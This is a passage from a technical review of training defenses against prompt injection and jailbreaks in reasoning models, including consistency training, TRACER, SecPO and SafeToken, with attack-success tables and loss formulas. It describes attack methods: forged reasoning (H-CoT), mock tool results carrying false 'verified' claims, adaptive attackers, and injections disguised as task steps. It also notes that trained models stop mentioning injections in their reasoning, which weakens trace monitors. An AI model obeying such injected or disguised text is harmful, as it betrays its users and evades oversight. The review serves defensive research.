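The first term is the usual score, which depends on content, and *d*ₖ is the number of entries in each of the vectors *q* and *k*. B is a learned number that depends on the two tokens' roles. It starts out strongly negative when a token in the model's or user's text attends to an untrusted token. A value of −5, for example, would multiply the untrusted token's weight relative to other tokens by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007.

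Without a defense, attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 17% to 33% of the time across four tests. Zhang and colleagues report that their method reduced these rates to near zero and kept chat quality about equal to the original model's.

The method suppresses untrusted text as well as labeling it, which could be a problem when the user needs information from that text. In the training examples with attacks, only the injected passage is labeled untrusted, and the surrounding document counts as permitted content. But an application that retrieves a web page usually doesn't know which sentence an attacker wrote, so it would have to mark the whole page as untrusted, and that might hide the facts the user asked for. The chat evaluation uses ordinary instructions, so it doesn't measure this problem.

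### When a tool label makes text more persuasive

Developers who cannot retrain a model might use the roles it already has. Since tool output ranks lowest in the hierarchy, they could present untrusted text as the result of a made-up tool call. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, tested this on models that judge other models' answers. The attacker submits a text in place of an answer and tries to get a good grade.

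They compared prompts with and without the mock tool result across seven models and three judging tasks. Attacks succeeded clearly more often with the tool result in 29 of 60 comparisons and less often in one. The other 30 were inconclusive. The effect was strongest when the model marked answers to school mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. The table gives the attack success rates for that task as percentages. In the last two columns, the prompt also warned the model not to trust the submitted answer.

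| Model | Everything in the user message | Instructions in the system message, answer in the user message | Answer in a mock tool result | Answer in the user message, with a warning | Answer in a mock tool result, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 43 | 60 | 2 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71 | 75 | 97 | 65 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 66 | 91 | 36 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 57 | 91 | 52 | 85 |
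| Gemma 4 26B | 48 | 26 | 53 | 34 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 50 | 52 | 80 | 36 | 68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89 | 91 | 100 | 81 | 99 |

Role confusion alone does not explain this pattern. If the models had ignored the tool label, moving the answer into a tool result should have made little difference. Gros and Gleave suggest that the models trusted the text more because it seemed to come from a tool. Search results and program output are usually accurate in training, and many of the successful attacks included a claim that the answer had already passed a check. A model can therefore recognize tool output, correctly give it no authority to issue instructions, and still believe a false statement in it. But the mock tool result also changes the prompt's layout, which may account for part of the effect.

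Most of the models ran without extended reasoning. When the researchers replayed the mathematics attacks against GPT-5.4-mini with medium reasoning, the success rate for the mock tool result fell from 97% to 27%, and the disadvantage compared with the other prompts shrank. They had developed the attacks against the model's default setting, so attacks designed for the reasoning setting might succeed more often.

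## Training for the same behavior with and without tampering

Role probes suggest that models often misjudge who wrote a text. Consistency training is meant to make misattributed text harmless without the model having to identify its author. It pairs a clean prompt with a tampered version and trains the model to respond to both the same way. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the tampered version adds a jailbreak or a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong opinion, to the clean prompt.

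Let *x* be the clean prompt and *x*′ the tampered one. Let π₀ be the model before training, which stays fixed, and π the model in training. The goal is

π(*z*, *y* | *x*′) ≈ π₀(*z*, *y* | *x*)

The model's own behavior on the clean prompt is the target, so nobody has to write an ideal answer. In the refund example, *x* would be the customer's request and *x*′ the same request with the pasted policy. If the model handles *x* correctly, it learns to refund $50 and forward the claim in both cases.

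### Matching outputs or activations

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, May 2026) compared two forms of this training on five reasoning models.

Output consistency training, which they call BCT, uses supervised fine-tuning. The original model writes a trace and an answer for the clean prompt, and the model in training learns to reproduce them after the tampered prompt. If *o* is this whole output, the loss is

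L_output = −Σ log π(*o*ₜ | *x*′, *o*₁ … *o*ₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens *t* of the output

Activation consistency training, or ACT, compares hidden states instead. The two prompts may share no wording, but both end with the same few tokens, which close the user's message and open the model's reasoning. There are typically about six of them. The loss is the squared distance between the hidden states at these tokens:

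L_activation = Σ ‖*h*(*x*′)[ℓ, *t*] − *h*₀(*x*)[ℓ, *t*]‖², summed over layers ℓ and shared tokens *t*

Here *h* comes from the model in training and *h*₀ from the original model. If a hidden state had only two entries, with values (1.0, 0.5) for the clean prompt and (0.2, 0.9) for the tampered one, the difference would add 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80 to the loss.

At the shared tokens, the model has read the whole prompt and is about to start its trace. A low loss therefore means a disguised request leaves the model in nearly the same state as the plain request. The method needs no written output, so the compute it uses does not grow with the length of the trace, whereas the targets in output training can reach 8,192 tokens. But the model can still use the tampered text while it writes, so matching states at the start does not guarantee matching traces. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer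 Stack* (2026) extends the idea to other internal quantities, including the attention weights.

For jailbreaks, Shah and colleagues trained each model on about 100 harmful requests, each paired with a disguised version that the original model would answer. For prompt injection, they used 500 ordinary tasks with and without an inserted instruction. Both methods used the same pairs. They also had a second loss on harmless prompts, where both versions are identical, to keep the model close to its original behavior:

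L = L_tampered + λ · L_harmless

### When a user tries to change a safety judgment

The static jailbreak test used one fixed disguised prompt for each of 98 new requests. For the adaptive test, Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each version of each model. The attacker had up to 40 attempts per request, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the attack worked.

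| Model | Static, no training | Static, output | Static, activation | Adaptive, no training | Adaptive, output | Adaptive, activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 | 51.0 | 2.4 | 100 | 36 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 18.4 | 0.0 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 97 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.5 | 14.3 | 11.2 | 88 | 57 | 33 |

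Neither method was clearly better on every model under static attack, but activation training was at least as good on all five under adaptive attack. The adaptive results are not upper limits on attack success, however. Against Qwen3-1.7B with output training, the adaptive attacker succeeded on 36% of requests, while the fixed prompts succeeded on 51% with a single attempt each, and a better adaptive attacker would presumably have done at least as well as the fixed prompts.

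Activation training reduced general ability more than output training did. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by 3 to 8 points with activation training and by at most about 2.5 points with output training. MMLU does not measure over-refusal, which is the more likely side effect of learning to refuse disguised requests.

Shah and colleagues also tested the trained models on flawed traces, which neither method had included in training. They took jailbreaks that the original model had answered, gave the trained models its compliant traces, and had them write only the answer. Models with activation training refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those with output training lost their robustness. When Qwen3-8B could extend the compliant trace before answering, it wrote another 342 tokens on average and then refused 95% of the time. Output training ties a refusal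 to the safe trace before it, so replacing the trace can remove the refusal. Activation training seems to settle the decision before the trace begins.

Part of that decision may be a general push toward refusal. Shah and colleagues averaged the change that activation training had made to Qwen3-8B's hidden states, rescaled this average to a vector of length 10, and added it to the original model's states. The model then refused every jailbreak, but also about 21% of harmless prompts. Subtracting the same vector from the trained model's states reduced its refusal rate on jailbreaks to about 1%. On Qwen3-1.7B, a similar edit made the original model refuse 56% of harmless prompts. The edits worked only partially on the other three models.

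### Learning from the model's own response

Output training has the weakness of all supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples, since the model practices only on text that the original model wrote. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model in training respond to the tampered prompt itself. The original model then scores each token of that response as if it had followed the clean prompt:

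δₜ = log π(*y*ₜ | *x*′, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) − log π₀(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Training makes tokens with a positive δ less likely and tokens with a negative δ more likely. Suppose the model begins its answer to a disguised harmful request with "Sure", a token it gave a probability of 0.6. If the original model would give "Sure" a probability of 0.01 after the plain request, δ is log(0.6/0.01) ≈ 4.1, and the update pushes the probability of "Sure" down strongly.

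On a static test, this method and fixed-output training both reduced the jailbreak success rate to 4% or less on all three models. Under adaptive attack, the attacker broke 12% of requests on Qwen3-4B and 4% on Qwen3-8B after fixed-output training, compared with 0% and 1% after on-policy training. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the paper's abstract reports that only 87% of attacks failed on average after fixed-output training, much lower than these figures imply. Shah and colleagues also used an attacker based on the same 7-billion-parameter model but found a 30% success rate on Qwen3-8B after output training, far above the 4% here, so an adaptive success rate depends as much on the attacker as on the defense.

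On-policy training also preserved more ability. After fixed-output training against jailbreaks, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell below 10% on three tests of science, mathematics and instruction following. Shah and colleagues' version of the same model still scored 80.7% on MMLU. A likely reason is that they added a loss on harmless prompts, which they found helped output training in particular.

Han and colleagues also applied their method to sycophancy, using multiple-choice questions to which a user asserts a wrong answer. The models chose the user's answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after fixed-output training and 8.1% after on-policy training. This is further evidence that the method can reduce a user's influence on a model's judgments, although these judgments were about facts rather than safety.

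### When an outsider redirects the task

In prompt injection, the user's request is legitimate, and the attack comes from a document, web page or other outside data. The model should carry on with the user's task, so refusing is usually a failure too. Shah and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a set of ordinary instructions, with an attacker who tries to make the answer begin with a particular word. The static figures are averages over four fixed attacks. For the adaptive figures, the attack on an example counts as successful if any of eight attempts worked.

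| Model | Static, no training | Static, output | Static, activation | Adaptive, no training | Adaptive, output | Adaptive, activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 80.6 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 96.3 | 94.4 | 59.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6 | 17.8 | 34.2 | 90.9 | 42.6 | 49.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3 | 27.6 | 39.3 | 100.0 | 57.4 | 37.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 76.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 96.3 |

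The results for static injections look almost as good as those for static jailbreaks, but adaptive injections defeated both methods much more often than adaptive jailbreaks did. On Qwen3-8B with activation training, the adaptive attacker succeeded on none of the jailbreak requests but hijacked 59% of the ordinary tasks. The two tests use different attackers and different criteria for success, so these rates are only roughly comparable. One plausible explanation for the gap is that jailbreak training can succeed by teaching a single response, refusal, while resisting an injection requires the model to do a different task correctly each time.

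Output training's lower score on Phi-4-reasoning is misleading, because the model resisted the attacker partly by losing most of its ability to do tasks correctly. Its accuracy on a set of clean classification tasks fell from 69.6% to 6.7% after that training.

### TRACER: varying the channel

A defense can also depend on the channel through which an injection arrives. Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026), in *TRACER*, trained models only against attacks that arrived as follow-up messages. The attacks succeeded 18% of the time in that form and 53% of the time when the researchers presented the same text as a retrieved document. TRACER, released in October 2026, therefore makes the channel part of the training. The models are the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, which write out their working but are not dedicated reasoning models, and the tasks are school mathematics problems. One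 training step works as follows:

1. The program selects a problem with a known answer, a misleading text and a channel. The text might be a false solution, a "verified" wrong answer or an order to ignore earlier reasoning.
2. The model solves the problem without interference. This produces the clean trace and answer.
3. The program formats the misleading text for the chosen channel, for example as a retrieved document, and adds it to the conversation.
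4. The model responds again, and the program calculates a reward for this response.
5. If the clean answer was right and the added text is invalid, a second loss penalizes the model for departing from the key statements in its clean trace.
6. Group-based reinforcement learning updates the model, with this loss included.

The reward has five parts:

R = 0.25 · answer + 0.25 · steps + 0.20 · anchors + 0.20 · revision + 0.10 · length

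"Answer" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. "Steps" is the average validity of the reasoning steps. "Anchors" measures how much the new trace supports or contradicts the statements in the clean trace. "Revision" is positive if the model keeps a correct answer against invalid evidence or corrects a wrong answer using valid evidence, and negative if invalid evidence changes a correct answer. "Length" is a penalty for correct responses that are much longer than the original.

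Suppose the problem is to find how many pencils are in 12 boxes of 8, and a document gives the answer as 84. Assume also that "revision" is +1 if the model keeps its correct answer and −1 if it switches to the wrong one. If the model keeps its answer of 96 and its reasoning is sound, the reward is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.90. If it switches to 84, contradicts its earlier statements, and only half of its steps are valid, the reward is 0 + 0.125 − 0.20 − 0.20 = −0.275.

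For each token position *t* in a key statement, the loss on the trace is

ℓₜ = α · KL(*p*ₜ ‖ *p*′ₜ) − (1 − α) · log *p*′ₜ(*z*ₜ)

where *p*ₜ and *p*′ₜ are the model's probabilities for the next token in the clean and attacked responses, *z*ₜ is the token in the clean trace, and α sets the balance between the two terms. In the example, this penalizes a low probability for "96" where the clean trace had it. The method matches the responses by position, so it may compare unrelated words if the attacked response opens with an extra sentence about the document.

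Training on retrieved documents made attacks through that channel less successful against the 3-billion-parameter model. Rewarding only the final answer reduced the attack success rate from 65.5% to 21.3%, using the full reward reduced it to 13.8%, and adding the loss on the trace reduced it to 6.1%. An attack counts as successful only if the model solved the problem without interference but got it wrong with interference.

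The next table shows how well this carried over to channels that were absent from training.

| Model size | Channels in training | Follow-up message | Retrieved document | Tool output | Message from another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | None | 41.4 | 65.5 | 59.4 | 46.5 |
| 3 billion | Document | 14.5 | 6.1 | 25.7 | 26.5 |
| 3 billion | Tool | 20.0 | 20.2 | 15.0 | 15.8 |
| 3 billion | Agent | 19.6 | 15.7 | 26.3 | 18.4 |
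| 3 billion | Document and tool | 11.3 | 5.2 | 21.7 | 17.5 |
| 7 billion | None | 9.5 | 34.3 | 36.6 | 16.8 |
| 7 billion | Document, one pass | 5.2 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 8.5 |

Every trained model was safer than its original version in every channel, including those it had not been trained on. But the model trained on documents was still about four times as vulnerable to tool output and agent messages as to documents. Training on documents and tools together gave the lowest average among the 3-billion-parameter models, 13.9%. Each rate comes from fewer than 200 problems, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

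Rewording the attacks raised the success rate against the document-trained model from 6.1% to 10.0%, and attacks written with knowledge of the defense raised it to 23.8%. Mishra and colleagues did not train an attacker against the model as Shah and colleagues did, so this is a milder adaptive test. The attacks are also meant to change the answer to a mathematics problem, so the results are not direct evidence about safety judgments.

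### SecPO: a different reference and stronger attacks

The same month, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, used the clean prompt to repair a flaw in Meta-SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign. Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimization. For each tampered prompt *x*′, it has a secure response *w*, which does the user's task, and an insecure response *l*, which follows the injection. The loss is −log σ(*m*), where σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and the margin is

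*m* = β [log π(*w* | *x*′) − log π₀(*w* | *x*′)] − β [log π(*l* | *x*′) − log π₀(*l* | *x*′)]

The margin measures how far the trained model has moved from the original model toward the secure response. But the original model is easy to hijack, so the margin can become large while the trained model is still insecure. SecPO replaces π₀(· | *x*′) with π₀(· | *x*), the original model's probabilities when the injection is absent. An ideal model would give these same probabilities on the tampered prompt, because it would ignore the injection and otherwise act like the original.

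The following log-probabilities are invented to show the difference.

| | Secure response | Insecure response |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, tampered prompt | −60 | −40 |
| Original model, clean prompt | −45 | −150 |
| Model in training, tampered prompt | −50 | −90 |

With β = 0.1, the margins are:

Meta-SecAlign: 0.1 × [(−50 + 60) − (−90 + 40)] = 6.0

SecPO: 0.1 × [(−50 + 45) − (−90 + 150)] = −6.5

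The size of the update is proportional to σ(−*m*), which is 0.002 for Meta-SecAlign and 0.998 for SecPO. Meta-SecAlign has almost stopped learning from this example, while SecPO keeps learning because the insecure response is still far more likely than it would be without the injection.

Chen and colleagues also replaced Meta-SecAlign's fixed attack templates with adversarial training. For each example, a second model proposes eight injections, the current version of the model being trained responds to them, and a judge scores how far each response follows the injection. After 30 rounds (240 injections), the strongest injection goes into the training example. The researchers ran this search on Llama 3.1 8B and reused the resulting 19,157 examples to train the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model.

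The table shows attack success rates against the Qwen model, in percent. SEP contains ordinary text tasks, and AgentDojo and DTaP test agents that use tools. The third column shows results from training with Meta-SecAlign's loss but with the stronger injections.

| Test | No defense | Meta-SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign with stronger injections | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, static | 98.9 | 2.9 | – | 1.8 |
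| SEP, genetic search, 800 attempts | 100.0 | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| SEP, tree search, 800 attempts | 100.0 | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| SEP, trained attacker, 10 attempts | 98.1 | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| AgentDojo, static | 26.9 | 2.2 | – | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, genetic search, 800 attempts | 81.3 | 78.8 | – | 8.8 |
| DTaP, fixed strong injections | 50.8 | 45.9 | – | 7.6 |

Meta-SecAlign and SecPO perform almost equally on SEP's static test, but Meta-SecAlign offers hardly any protection under adaptive attack. Both changes contributed to the improvement. The adaptive tests also use different attacks from the one in training, so the model did not just learn to resist one search method. The average score on six tests of general ability barely changed, from 88.9% before training to 89.1% afterwards.

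The attacks that still worked were less like commands and usually presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the model also completed the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

Chen and colleagues switched off the Qwen model's reasoning in training and testing, so SecPO's results do not show what would happen to a reasoning trace. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model with reasoning on, using the token-by-token comparison that Han and colleagues applied to jailbreaks. In tests on SEP with reasoning off, a trained attacker with 10 attempts succeeded on 9.0% of tasks, and when Chen and colleagues retested the method using a genetic search with 800 attempts, the attack succeeded on 86.7%. Retraining on SecPO's stronger injections lowered these rates to 0.4% and 34.4%. On DTaP,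 with reasoning on, it lowered the attack success rate from 48.4% to 15.5%.

SecPO and SecOPD both assume that the user is honest and that the application labels untrusted data correctly. Their low attack success rates therefore do not apply when a user disguises a harmful request or pastes in a false safety policy.

### Copied mistakes

A perfectly consistent model is only as good on tampered prompts as the original was on clean ones. R1-7B, for example, responds safely to about 36% of StrongREJECT's requests. If output training worked perfectly on that model, it would still respond unsafely to about 64% of the disguised versions of those requests. It would also still refuse any harmless requests that the original refused. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their training signal depends on the original model behaving correctly on the clean prompt. A developer would therefore need to train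 such a model on safe reasoning first, or remove the pairs in which the response to the clean prompt is wrong.

TRACER partly avoids this problem because it has access to the correct answers. It preserves the clean trace only if that trace led to a correct answer, and it rewards the model for correcting an earlier mistake. But borderline safety requests, unlike mathematics problems, often have no single answer that a program can check.

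### Text the model should use

Consistency training also assumes that the added text should not change the response. Suppose a user asks for a translation of an email that contains an injected command. The correct response translates the command without obeying it, but the training target omits it because the target comes from a prompt with the clean email. Chen and colleagues distinguish between disregarding injected text and processing it as data, and state that their training aims to make the model disregard it.

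Models trained this way can still use ordinary data. On AgentDyn, where agents must change their plans based on what they find, the SecPO model completed 71.7% of tasks, the same as the original model. In one task, it looked up a pair of shoes, found that their rating was below the user's minimum and bought a better pair. Mishra and colleagues put useful evidence and an injection in the same document, tool output or agent message. Injections changed 14% to 18% of the TRACER model's correct answers, compared with 46% to 58% of the original model's.

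A model that resists an attack may still fail to finish the user's task. In AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, SecOPD reduced attack success from 67.6% to 24.8%, but the share of user tasks completed under attack also fell, from 72.4% to 50.5%. Peng and colleagues also point out that a reasoning model trained this way learns not to mention the injection in its reasoning, because the target trace comes from a prompt without one. A monitor that reads the trace would then find fewer signs of an attack.

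The assumption is hardest to defend when the added text has real authority. In the refund case with delegation, the customer's terms should change the refund from $50 to $120, so training the model to ignore them would teach the wrong answer. The same applies to safety if a developer's system message lets verified clinicians receive more detailed drug information. Training data would need matched pairs in which the added text changes the correct response, and the targets would have to reflect that change instead of reusing the model's response to the clean prompt.

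## How the defenses perform on hijacking styles absent from training

Developers can train a model on only a small fraction of the attacks it will face, so a defense that stops only familiar attacks is of little use. Tests of unfamiliar attacks differ greatly in how far they depart from the training attacks. Some change only the harmful request, while others also change who wrote the inserted text, where it appears and its style of argument.

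### Degrees of novelty

Suppose that four features describe an attack:

*a* = (request, writer, channel, argument)

The writer is the person or model that produced the inserted text. The channel is the place where the text enters, such as the user's message, a tool's output or the reasoning trace. A test can then go beyond the training data in five ways:

- New requests in a known style: only the request changes. Shah and colleagues' static jailbreak test, for example, applied one fixed disguise to 98 new requests.
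- Prefixes from a new model: the kind of mistake stays the same, but another model wrote it.
- A new channel: a misleading text that arrived as a retrieved document in training arrives as tool output in the test.
- A new form of argument: the training data contains excuses about the user's profession, for example, while the attack hides the request in a programming exercise.
- An adaptive attacker: someone studies the trained model and chooses the attack accordingly.

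The last case differs mathematically from the others. Let D be a fixed collection of attacks and A everything the attacker could try against a model π:

fixed test: average of P(unsafe | *a*, π) over the attacks in D

ideal adaptive test: maximum of P(unsafe | *a*, π) over the attacks in A

If A contains all of D, the maximum over A is at least as high as the average over D. Real attackers rarely find that maximum, so even an adaptive test can understate the danger.

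### Forged reasoning in the user's message

H-CoT, the 2025 attack that gave hijacked chains of thought their name, differs from these defenses' training data in both where the forged reasoning appears and how it argues. It places the reasoning in the user's message and introduces the harmful aim gradually, so that the request appears less serious than it is. Recovery training places flawed reasoning in the model's own trace, while SafeChain and STAR-1 contain no flawed reasoning.

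*Self-ReSET* tested six versions of two distilled R1 models on H-CoT. The table shows the percentage of safe answers each version gave on H-CoT and on StrongREJECT's ordinary harmful prompts. DAPO is reinforcement learning without unsafe starting points.

| Training | R1-7B, StrongREJECT | R1-7B, H-CoT | R1-8B, StrongREJECT | R1-8B, H-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 0 | 51.4 | 0 |
| SafeChain | 61.0 | 1.0 | 70.1 | 0.5 |
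| STAR-1 | 98.1 | 1.0 | 99.8 | 0.5 |
| DAPO | 95.6 | 3.0 | 99.3 | 1.0 |
| RECAP | 95.8 | 2.0 | 98.9 | 10.5 |
| *Self-ReSET* | 97.5 | 23.5 | 98.0 | 37 |

On ordinary requests, the last four methods score within three points of one another for each model. On H-CoT, their scores range from 0.5% to 37%, so results on ordinary requests barely predict which model will withstand forged reasoning. Even the best version of R1-8B gave an unsafe answer 63% of the time.

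The gap between *Self-ReSET* and RECAP on H-CoT is unlikely to be due to chance. The H-CoT scores are all multiples of 0.5, which would fit 50 prompts with four answers each. Even if the four answers to a prompt always agreed, leaving only 50 independent results, the gap would exceed three standard errors for both models.

It is less clear how unfamiliar the H-CoT attack was. The prompts come from a public collection that the attack's creators built with DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek distilled both tested models from R1's outputs. No defense used H-CoT in training, but the forged reasoning probably resembled the models' own. This may have made the attack unusually strong, since Ye and colleagues found that forged reasoning works mainly through its style. *Self-ReSET* did not run this test on its third model, Qwen3-8B. Doing so might have shown whether a model from another family is less vulnerable.

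Zhou and colleagues, a separate group, also included H-CoT in their tests of SARA, their method, which rewards safe reasoning as well as safe answers. Their results for RECAP are much better. The table gives the percentage of safe answers for R1-14B and for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that DeepSeek distilled from a newer version of R1.

| Training | Distilled Qwen3-8B | R1-14B |
|---|---|---|
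| None | 16 | 16 |
| STAR-1 | 14 | 18 |
| SafeChain | 24 | 24 |
| SafePath | 22 | 14 |
| RECAP | 50 | 56 |
| SARA | 52 | 56 |

In both studies, imitating safe traces gave little protection. Their results for RECAP differ, with RECAP reaching only 2.0% and 10.5% in the first study. Too little training is unlikely to explain the difference, because *Self-ReSET* gave its RECAP baseline six passes through the data and its own method only three. But the studies used different base models, training prompts, reward signals and safety classifiers, and neither isolates the effect of any one of these.

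SARA made reasoning traces safer after bad prefixes, but it had no clear advantage over RECAP against forged reasoning in the prompt. If the test had 50 prompts, the two methods differed by only one answer on the 8-billion-parameter model.

Zhou and colleagues also tried an attack that fills the prompt with 16 examples meant to encourage compliance. The original 8-billion-parameter model already gave safe answers 95.5% of the time, so RECAP's 100% is only weak evidence that its training generalizes to unseen attacks. R1-14B started lower, and its score rose from 74.75% to 82.25% with STAR-1, 90.5% with SafeChain and 96.6% with RECAP.

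### Learning to check answers

*Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* presents SInternal, which resists H-CoT without being trained to recover from bad reasoning. The model first answers harmful and harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 then critiques each selected answer and judges whether it is safe. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the critique and verdict given the prompt, the answer and the safety rules. Reinforcement learning on safe answers can follow.

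The next table gives the percentage of safe answers on H-CoT before and after that second stage.

| First stage | R1-7B, before | R1-7B, after | R1-8B, before | R1-8B, after | R1-14B, before | R1-14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| SafeChain | 0 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| STAR-1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 2 |
| SInternal | 8 | 36 | 6 | 62 | 10 | 38 |

Neither stage was enough alone. Learning to check answers seems to have given reinforcement learning a useful behavior to strengthen, while safe traces did so only modestly and mainly in R1-8B. *Self-ReSET* shares six of this paper's seven authors, so the two sets of low scores for SafeChain and STAR-1 are not fully independent.

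An ablation suggests that the checking skill carried over to unfamiliar disguises because the training included written critiques. When the researchers removed the critiques and trained R1-14B only on the verdicts, the model still handled plain requests almost as well, with unsafe answers on StrongREJECT rising from 0.6% to 2.9%. On Fortress's adversarial prompts, unsafe answers rose from 19.2% to 46.8%.

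The protection did not extend equally to Trotter, another attack designed for reasoning models. On R1-7B, Trotter's success rate was 23.7% both before any training and after SInternal with reinforcement learning. On R1-14B, the same training reduced the rate from 54.0% to 21.7%. Resistance to H-CoT therefore does not reliably indicate resistance to attacks on reasoning in general.

### When the attack changes the judgment of harm

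*First Token Matters* offers an explanation for defenses that stop plain requests but not disguised ones. The researchers first identified directions in a model's hidden states that promote refusal. They took these directions from an ordinary chat model with the same base as each distilled R1 model, and measured the strength of refusal at token position *t* as

S_t = (1/L) Σ *h*(ℓ, *t*) · *v*(ℓ), summed over layers ℓ

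L is the number of layers, *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the hidden state at a layer, and *v*(ℓ) is that layer's refusal direction. While reading a harmful prompt, the R1 models had scores fairly similar to the chat models' scores, but the R1 models' scores fell sharply at the first token they generated. The researchers infer that the models still detected the harm but lost the tendency to refuse as they began to reason.

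Forcing the trace to begin with the single word "Safety" lowered the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 4.5% for R1-8B and from 49.2% to 20.1% for R1-7B. SafeToken is an artificial token trained for the same purpose. It is one embedding of about 4,000 numbers, placed at the end of the prompt, and the rest of the model stays unchanged. The table gives attack success rates in percent. GCG is an attack that appends an optimized string of characters to the request.

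| Model | StrongREJECT | AdvBench | GCG | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 49.2 | 50.3 | 64.5 | 52.7 |
| R1-7B with SafeToken | 4.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 24.9 |
| R1-8B | 37.3 | 35.0 | 62.0 | 50.8 |
| R1-8B with SafeToken | 2.2 | 0.6 | 25.3 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8 | 1.2 | 43.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-8B with SafeToken | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 16.4 |

The repair nearly eliminated unsafe answers to plain requests but left many successful jailbreaks. The paper's explanation is that a jailbreak can act earlier, by changing whether the model considers the request harmful at all. A simple calculation illustrates the limit. Let *h* be the chance that the model judges a request harmful, and *r* the chance that it refuses once it has done so. Ignoring refusals for other reasons,

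P(refuse) = *h* · *r*

Suppose that *h* is 0.95 for a plain request and *r* is 0.5, so the model refuses 47.5% of the time. Raising *r* to 0.98 increases this to 93%. If a disguise lowers *h* to 0.4, the model refuses only 39% of the time with *r* at 0.98, and only 40% even with *r* at 1. False policy text and gradually introduced harmful aims would both lower *h*, because they persuade the model that there is nothing to refuse.

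The researchers did not measure how the model judged harm under jailbreaks, so this remains a hypothesis. Mao and colleagues' analysis of unsafe WildJailbreak traces allows a rough check. In about 20% of those traces the model never recognized the risk, and in roughly 40% of the rest it reinterpreted the request as innocent. The model therefore misjudged harm in about 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52% of the failures. SafeToken left 41% to 47% of the original WildJailbreak failures in place, which is broadly compatible with that estimate, although the two studies used different models.

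The initial drop in refusal relative to the chat models is also an incomplete explanation. The drop was about nine times as large in R1-8B as in R1-7B, yet SafeToken reduced unsafe answers to plain requests by at least 90% in both. R1-8B also showed a noticeable drop on harmless prompts.

Adding SafeToken to models already trained on STAR-1 changed little. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak went from 15.1% to 12.0% for R1-7B, from 7.8% to 8.2% for R1-8B and from 5.5% to 4.9% for Qwen3-8B. If most of the remaining failures happen because the models misjudge requests, stronger refusal would probably add little.

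### Replaced traces and repeated resets

Peng and colleagues tested RECAP on two harder versions of the prefix attack. In the first, they replaced the entire trace with unsafe reasoning and closed it, so the model had to answer immediately. On StrongREJECT, R1-8B gave safe answers 98.08% of the time with RECAP, compared with 70.29% with DAPO. For R1-14B, the figures were 96.49% and 73.48%.

This result is surprising because RECAP teaches recovery during reasoning, and here the model had no opportunity to reason. RECAP must also have changed how the model answers after a bad trace, which is the factor π(*y* | *x*, *z*). This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that RECAP often produces safe answers after unsafe reasoning.

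Zhou and colleagues found similar evidence in three models without RECAP training. In the deeper layers, the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts differed more at the start of the answer than at the start of the reasoning trace. They attribute this to training that rewards only answers. Another possible reason is that a model has more text from which to recognize a harmful request by the time it begins its answer.

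In the second test, Peng and colleagues let R1-8B continue from an unsafe prefix, then told it to disregard its reasoning and inserted the prefix again. The table gives the percentage of safe answers by number of rounds.

| Training | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 79.23 | 70.29 | 69.65 |
| RECAP | 98.72 | 98.08 | 97.44 |

Across the 313 prompts, the two extra rounds produced 30 more unsafe answers with DAPO and four more with RECAP. RECAP's recovery therefore persists when the attacker repeats the same method. But the attacker did not search for a more effective prefix after each failure, so the test provides little evidence about attackers who adapt.

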